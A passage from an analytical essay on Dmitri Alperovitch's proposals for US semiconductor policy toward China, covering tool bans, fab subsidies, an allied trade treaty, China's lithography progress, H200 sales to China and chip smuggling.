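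- From December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from SMIC or two Chinese memory makers.

Most Chinese chips reach the United States inside other products, so a tariff on chips imported on their own misses them. Alperovitch asked Congress for "component tariffs" on the Chinese chips inside imported appliances or cars, and for an early-warning system for overcapacity. Component tariffs would cover more of these chips but would be hard to administer, since many importers do not know who made every chip in their products.

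His proposed ban on chipmaking tools would also slow China's expansion in foundational chips. But if it worked as fast as he told CyberWire it would, carmakers and appliance makers around the world would suddenly lose the Chinese chips they already rely on. A ban on new machines that still allowed servicing of existing ones would give other countries time to build replacement fabs.

### Fabs in America and among its allies

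Alperovitch told CyberWire that the CHIPS Act invests about $75 billion in American chipmaking. Steinfeld (2025) gives the more usual figure of $52 billion, which covers grants, research and some smaller programmes. Officials estimated at the time that the Act's tax credit for new chip plants would cost about $24 billion more, so Alperovitch's figure is about right if it includes the credit.

Alperovitch told Quartz that the CHIPS Act had "stirred up a chips race all over the world", because Japan, South Korea and the European Union responded with their own subsidies. He put public and private commitments outside China at $1.2 trillion, without giving a source. The figure is plausible, since companies had announced more than half a trillion dollars of projects in the United States alone by 2025. But companies may announce a decade of spending that never happens. Intel, for instance, cancelled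 its planned plants in Germany and Poland in July 2025.

Alperovitch doesn't mind where the new fabs go as long as they are outside China and, ideally, outside Taiwan. He says Europe, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are all "just fine". Spreading fabs out makes sense for deterrence, since a war over Taiwan would do less damage if more of them were elsewhere. But he told CyberWire that there was "zero chance" of displacing Taiwan in the coming decade.

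Alperovitch called TSMC's Arizona fabs "a drop in the bucket" in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, and their expected output supports him. In 2022, TSMC expected the two fabs together to produce about 600,000 wafers a year. Even at full output, they would add less than 4 percent to its worldwide capacity of around 17 million. The first fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, including processors for Nvidia, and TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production in the second in 2027. TSMC introduced its newer 2-nanometre process in Taiwan.

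New fabs also need engineers. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant by about a year and blamed a shortage of skilled workers. Alperovitch proposes admitting more immigrants on the basis of skill. He told CyberWire that immigrants or their children had founded or were running Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Apple, Tesla and SpaceX, and that every talented person who leaves China for America also weakens China. The Trump administration moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers.

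### An economic NATO

The Treaty of Allied Market Economies is meant to keep the allies united while they cut China off from chipmaking tools and build fabs elsewhere. Its members would be the United States and open market economies in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and they would promise to retaliate jointly. Alperovitch described the treaty to CyberWire as "sort of an economic NATO", and Petersen likens the promise to NATO's Article 5, on mutual defence.

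A treaty like this could help restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. If the Netherlands stopped servicing ASML's machines in China, Beijing could punish Dutch exporters, and the Dutch would be more willing to take that risk if a dozen other economies had promised to retaliate. But the treaty would not make up for ASML's lost sales. It also would not address pressure from Washington, which the Dutch were objecting to in 2026.

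Alperovitch sees part of this problem. In April 2025, after an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Japanese and South Korean officials were talking with China about a joint response to American tariffs, he said America should use tariffs sparingly on its friends. No government has since adopted the treaty.

### China's progress since the book

Alperovitch's 2024 forecasts of how long China would need to build a complete supply chain ranged from "well over a decade" to "decades". Since then, China has advanced much faster in some parts of the chain than in others.

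China has done best at making chips on foreign machines. SMIC has gone from 7 nanometres to a process in the 5-nanometre class without EUV. According to estimates in a 2026 commentary from the Asia Society, this process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and its yield, the share of chips that work, is about a third of TSMC's. If the cost figure is per wafer, each working chip costs more than four times as much as TSMC's. Alperovitch told Congress that SMIC's 7-nanometre chips should have surprised no one, because TSMC had shown that DUV machines could make them. That is true, but it also means keeping EUV out of China was never enough to stop it from making fairly advanced chips.

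*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese toolmakers have also become strong in etching and deposition. They lag far behind in lithography, producing about five DUV machines a year to ASML's 130. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines and was moving towards limited commercial use.

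One of these "home-grown" machines depends on foreign lenses. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that SMIC and Huawei are both testing a DUV machine co-developed by the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. Its projection lenses come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. China cannot build such machines in quantity until it makes its own lenses or secures a steady foreign supply. The same report says Huawei finances the suppliers and gets their tools into fabs. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan says the effort needs thousands of vendors and customers to move together, and that Huawei is acting as its project manager.

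EUV is further off. News emerged in December 2025 that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype that could generate EUV light, with help from former ASML engineers. The government reportedly wanted working chips from it by 2028, but according to James it had made none by August 2026. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a separate EUV light source, described in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). The company claims that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese. The source produces 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use several hundred. Photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, so a weak source slows every exposure. Li estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production, and it is only one component of a lithography machine. Jo (2026) is similarly unimpressed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

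"Well over a decade" still looks like a reasonable estimate of how long China would need to build a complete supply chain that can match the best foreign one. EUV took nearly two decades to go from ASML's first prototype to volume chip production. China should be quicker because it knows the method works and has hired people who have done it before, so "decades" looks too long.

Alperovitch's strategy needs less than that. China is unlikely to have EUV machines in mass production for most of 2028 to 2032, the years when he most fears an invasion. But by then it might have enough of its own DUV machines to keep making 7-nanometre and older chips without foreign help. These chips would be expensive and behind the frontier, but good enough for its weapons and much of its industry, so an embargo would frighten Beijing much less.

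### Do the controls speed China up?

Petersen, a CIA veteran who admired the book, suspects that China "will find many work arounds" to the limits on advanced technology. He attributes this suspicion partly to an analyst's habitual pessimism and hopes he is wrong.

Other critics go further and argue that the controls help China. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points to Huawei, which seemed finished when Washington cut it off in 2019 but weaned itself off American technology. Campanella and Haigh (2025) think coercion "may have even accelerated Chinese innovation". The Cipher Brief reported that controls "supercharged" China's long push for self-sufficiency.

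Alperovitch answered this argument in a December 2025 discussion of AI chips by saying, "They're doing that anyway." He has often cited Made in China 2025 as evidence. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told The Wire China that China would have marched towards self-sufficiency "regardless of what we did". In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller also said that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. He added that Chinese chip funding did not seem to have grown because of them, and that nobody had explained why the controls would make Beijing's policies wiser.

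In May 2024 China launched a third national chip fund of $47 billion, about as large as the first two together, which undermines the claim that its funding had already reached its limit. Beijing might have launched the fund even without the controls.

The reply also addresses only what the Chinese government wanted, whereas Chinese companies wanted the best machines, which were foreign. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller argues that Washington turned willing customers of American firms into customers of Beijing's suppliers. The history of lithography fits his argument. Stanciuc notes that for years China had ambitions and scattered suppliers, but no one who could get a fab to commit to an unproven domestic tool. Fabs that cannot buy from ASML have far more reason to commit to one.

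Controls can still slow China's chipmakers even as they help its toolmakers. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Jordan Schneider suggested that without controls SMIC would by now be ahead of Intel, and Chhabra, a former White House official, agreed. Nobody can test that, but SMIC's costs and yields make it plausible that EUV machines would have helped it advance much further. The Asia Society commentary argues that the controls are meant to force Chinese firms onto worse technology during a few critical years.

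This defence works best at the leading edge, where China has no substitute for what it loses. Alperovitch would extend the ban to every node, including older ones where Chinese toolmakers are already competitive or nearly so. The ban would hurt China less at those older nodes, and it would give Chinese toolmakers a large protected market, with the revenue and production experience they need to move on to machines that are harder to make.

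## AI, advanced chips and what may be sold to China

Alperovitch would sell China almost any finished chip, but not the most advanced GPUs, because China could use them to build powerful AI. The book treats AI as one of four decisive technologies, but he made most of his arguments about particular chips and rules in interviews after it was published.

### Why he would withhold GPUs

Alperovitch told ChinaTalk in 2024 that years of work with machine learning had shown him its limits and made him sceptical of AI, but that newer neural networks had changed his mind. In December 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China*, he called AI essential to American military dominance and intelligence work. He also expected it to transform civilian industry, so he thought GPUs sold to China would strengthen its carmakers and energy companies as well as its army and spies.

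Alperovitch compared selling advanced chips to China to selling supercomputers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, which he said nobody even considered. But the American company Control Data applied to sell Moscow a supercomputer for weather forecasting, and the Carter administration refused in 1977. The refusal supports his argument, but the decision was less obvious at the time than he suggests.

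Washington can do little about China's supply of data, researchers or electricity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in every ingredient of AI except compute. Alperovitch likewise said that compute was the one thing China lacked.

Developers need the most compute to train a model, which involves running huge amounts of data through thousands of chips at once. They also need compute to run the finished model, which is called inference. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a Chinese developer with a fixed stock of chips would quickly fall behind, and to keep up it would need smugglers to bring in far more computing power every year.

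### What he would sell

The only advanced GPUs Alperovitch specified in the 2024 interview were 3-nanometre ones. He did not say whether a GPU would stop counting as advanced once a better one replaced it. He later opposed selling the H200, although TSMC makes it on an older process and it was no longer Nvidia's best chip. This suggests that he would be slow to stop counting a GPU as advanced, if he did so at all.

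Alperovitch would also let Chinese customers use American AI models, provided they did not use them for military purposes or domestic surveillance. These conditions are easier to enforce on a model than on an exported chip, which keeps working however its owner uses it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off, though customers may lie about who they are.

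That control disappears if someone steals the model. In the ChinaTalk interview, Alperovitch said the government should protect AI models as it protects nuclear weapon designs, with polygraph tests for everyone who handles the models, armed guards at data centres and federal vetting of employees. He was still pessimistic, because a model is only a file and a major state would put great resources into stealing it.

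Schneider worried that such measures would scare off foreign researchers, whom Alperovitch also wants to attract. Alperovitch replied that American intelligence agencies already employ Chinese immigrants who have become citizens and passed background checks. But AI companies also hire many people who are not yet citizens, and those people would find his system much harder to join.

### DeepSeek and the AI Diffusion Rule

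In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a model that came close to the best American ones. In April, Alperovitch told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek's engineers had reported training it on Nvidia's H800 chips. After Washington restricted the more capable H100 in October 2022, Nvidia slowed the connection between chips just enough to get under the legal limit and sold the result to China as the H800. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened the limits from November 17, 2023, but Chinese companies had about a year to stock up before then.

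In December 2025 Alperovitch contradicted his earlier account, telling ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had used H100s and that these had been unrestricted "until recently". He was wrong about the restrictions, because the 2022 controls covered the H100. The H800 account also suits his argument better, because it shows a Chinese company succeeding with American chips that regulators had been too slow to stop. He has also said that DeepSeek probably smuggled in some H100s.

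Alperovitch praised the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, as a "remarkable" attempt to control advanced chips worldwide. By his account, it put countries into three groups. A few close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy at all. Everyone else could get limited numbers, mainly through American cloud companies. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule also covered the weights of closed AI models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and that its developer keeps private.

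Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced that month that it was withdrawing the rule. The bureau never enforced it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The administration had already allowed sales of the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, as the Washington Examiner reported. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Alperovitch called the decision "a disaster" and complained that Washington had got nothing from China in return.

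Alperovitch's best argument was that it matters where the chips are located. Chinese companies could already rent advanced GPUs in Malaysia, but Chinese intelligence agencies would not put classified data on a foreign public cloud. He expected the Chinese government to take H200s from private companies in China for military use.

The official terms are in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. The bureau had previously presumed that it would deny licences for these chips. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

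- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert foundry capacity from them;
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including anyone using the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

The first condition resembles the GAIN Act, a bill Alperovitch supported that would have given American buyers priority. None of the conditions would easily prevent the Chinese state from taking the chips after delivery.

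Beijing was the larger obstacle to sales. Chinese customs officials said in January that H200s were "not permitted", according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. The Chinese government later let a few companies import some but discouraged others, and Nvidia expected no meaningful shipments in the near term. Alperovitch had predicted that Beijing would limit imports to protect demand for Huawei's chips.

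### How much three million H200s would add

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis compares Huawei with Nvidia by multiplying the number of AI chips each makes by the performance of each chip. The table uses the analysis's high case for Huawei, which assumes twice the largest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 production.

| Year | Huawei AI chips | Nvidia AI chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
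|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4 to 5% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

Huawei goes from making 18 percent as many chips as Nvidia to making 40 percent as many, but its share of compute falls because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Huawei's new chips for 2026 have weaker specifications than its best chip of 2025.

Three million H200s would equal about 9 percent of the compute Nvidia makes in 2026, or roughly twice what Huawei makes. Adding them to Huawei's output would roughly triple China's supply of new compute that year. The analysis estimates that China could not make that much itself until 2028 or 2029.

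The January rule makes sales of three million H200s to China unlikely. Under the 50 percent limit, Nvidia would first have to ship six million to American customers, which is more than all the AI chips it made in 2025. The calculation still shows why Alperovitch was alarmed, because even a million H200s would provide more than half as much compute as Huawei's output for the year.

He also said that H200s for China would use up a scarce supply of chips. CSIS disagrees, because the H200 uses a different node, packaging and memory from Nvidia's newest design, Vera Rubin. This answers only part of his objection, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are made with the same family of TSMC processes as the H200.

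### Smuggled and rented chips

Alperovitch argued in April 2025 that the many chips shipped to Malaysia and Singapore must be going on to China, because those countries were "not building huge data centers". But Malaysia was building many, and some of them rented GPUs to Chinese companies. China was therefore getting American compute both by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad, and renting was mostly legal.

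Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware. American officials suspected it of helping Chinese customers get around export controls, according to *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026). In 2024, inspectors at a Malaysian site reportedly found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the investigations continue.

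McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that a new Singapore parent company took over Megaspeed three weeks after Washington barred sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, though it had no customers and hardly any money. Nvidia reportedly put it on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not say how many chips it had received.

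The government had tightened the rules two weeks before the hearing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such compute have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see.

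Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company. This restores for five countries some of the restrictions that the Diffusion Rule would have placed on most of the world. The same document formally repeals that rule.

The new rule took effect on November 19 and largely does what Alperovitch had wanted in Malaysia, but it leaves some gaps. McGuire points out that American controls do not stop Chinese firms inside the United States from buying AI chips, and he suspects that Megaspeed got some of its supply from such a firm. He expects Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would restrict sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. One expert told The Cipher Brief that technology to verify a chip's location could make smuggling negligible if Washington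 had the political will.

### Does selling chips make China dependent?

Alperovitch wants China to rely on American chips, and Huang gives the same reason for selling it GPUs. Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who build on its chips will find it hard to switch. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, explains that programmers use Nvidia's CUDA platform, which has a large collection of software tools and works with the most popular AI frameworks. Moving between CUDA and Huawei's platform, CANN, can cause costly delays, and developers who have moved may not want to go back.

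Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that "chips aren't cocaine", meaning that buyers can switch to other chips. He said the leading American models Claude and Gemini were reportedly trained on Amazon's and Google's chips, that companies had switched chips within months, and that AI could now rewrite software for a different chip. He said Chinese companies would leave Nvidia in "days or weeks" once Huawei's chips were good enough.

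Alperovitch is probably right that CUDA will not lock in large AI companies for long, but Google is a poor example of a quick switch, since it has been developing its own chips and software for about a decade. Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese companies are increasingly designing products for domestic chips. This shows that they can switch, as he says, but also that they may not return, as ITIF fears.

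Even if he is right about software, China would still depend on Nvidia for as long as Huawei could not make enough chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations figures suggest that this will last for years. By the logic of unidirectional entanglement, that dependence is a reason to sell GPUs. His exception for them makes sense only if the harm China could do with the chips outweighs the leverage gained by selling them. That is a reasonable judgement about military AI, but it is a different argument from the one about addiction.

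Renting computing power to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips might have avoided some of the problem, because an American company can cut off access to its data centre at once, whereas chips already in China would keep working through a war over Taiwan. The November rule restricts large-scale renting because China can use rented compute to train models with military uses, and those models remain useful after the rental ends.

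### The case against the GPU controls

ITIF (2025) supports keeping the most advanced chipmaking tools from China, so it rejects only half of Alperovitch's policy. It argues that GPU sales to China take revenue from Huawei and pay for American research. It adds that China already has about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity and a surplus at home, and that Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them together.

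These claims do not fit together well. ITIF also reports that Chinese companies have strong demand for H200s, which is hard to explain if China has compute to spare. Huawei's large systems exist, but the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei could build only about 600 of its 8,192-chip systems by 2027.

By contrast, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that strict controls made sense if AI was about to surpass people at every mental task, but that progress had reached a plateau. Results later that year contradicted the claim of a plateau. In September, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In November, the independent evaluator METR reported that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.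 Since Brookings tied its conclusion to the pace of progress, its reasoning now supports tighter controls.

Its other point is still persuasive. Brookings reports that the Chinese company Zhipu built a capable model, GLM-5, entirely on domestic chips. Controls therefore cannot keep China from building good models, but they can limit how many it trains and how widely it runs them.

Mueller rejects the whole framework. He says AI is an information system with mostly civilian uses, and that there is no race because there is no finish line. He recalls that Washington also treated cryptography as a weapon in the 1990s and tried to control its export, but gave up under pressure from business and civil society. He says this benefited American companies and internet security.

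Alperovitch expects the contest with China to go on indefinitely, so his argument does not require an end point. A mostly civilian technology can still matter a great deal in war. Cryptography is also a weak comparison, because anyone can copy an encryption program but very few factories can make an advanced GPU. Mueller is more convincing when he warns that controls on compute must keep expanding to work at all. They began with chips sold to China and now cover data centres in third countries and the customers who rent from them.

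### A policy that keeps changing

Huminski writes in Diplomatic Courier that the book leaves out American politics and that Washington's ability to carry out the plan is an open question. He quotes Alperovitch asking whether a true national strategy should "really change so frequently", so Alperovitch recognises the problem, though his plan does not solve it.

The H200 decision supports Huminski's view. In 2024 Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that China was the one issue on which Washington largely agreed, but that agreement did not settle which chips to sell. He believed that most of the Trump administration opposed the H200 sales, and Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had backed the GAIN Act. But Huang won over the president by calling him persistently. Eleven months later the administration tightened the rules while Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security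 issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who said they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

Alperovitch took some comfort from Trump's habit of changing his mind, because "whatever happens today can be undone tomorrow". But Schneider pointed out that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were unlikely to stake their futures on Nvidia chips that the next announcement might take away. Every such reversal, whether it loosens or tightens the rules, therefore weakens a plan that needs China to rely on American suppliers.
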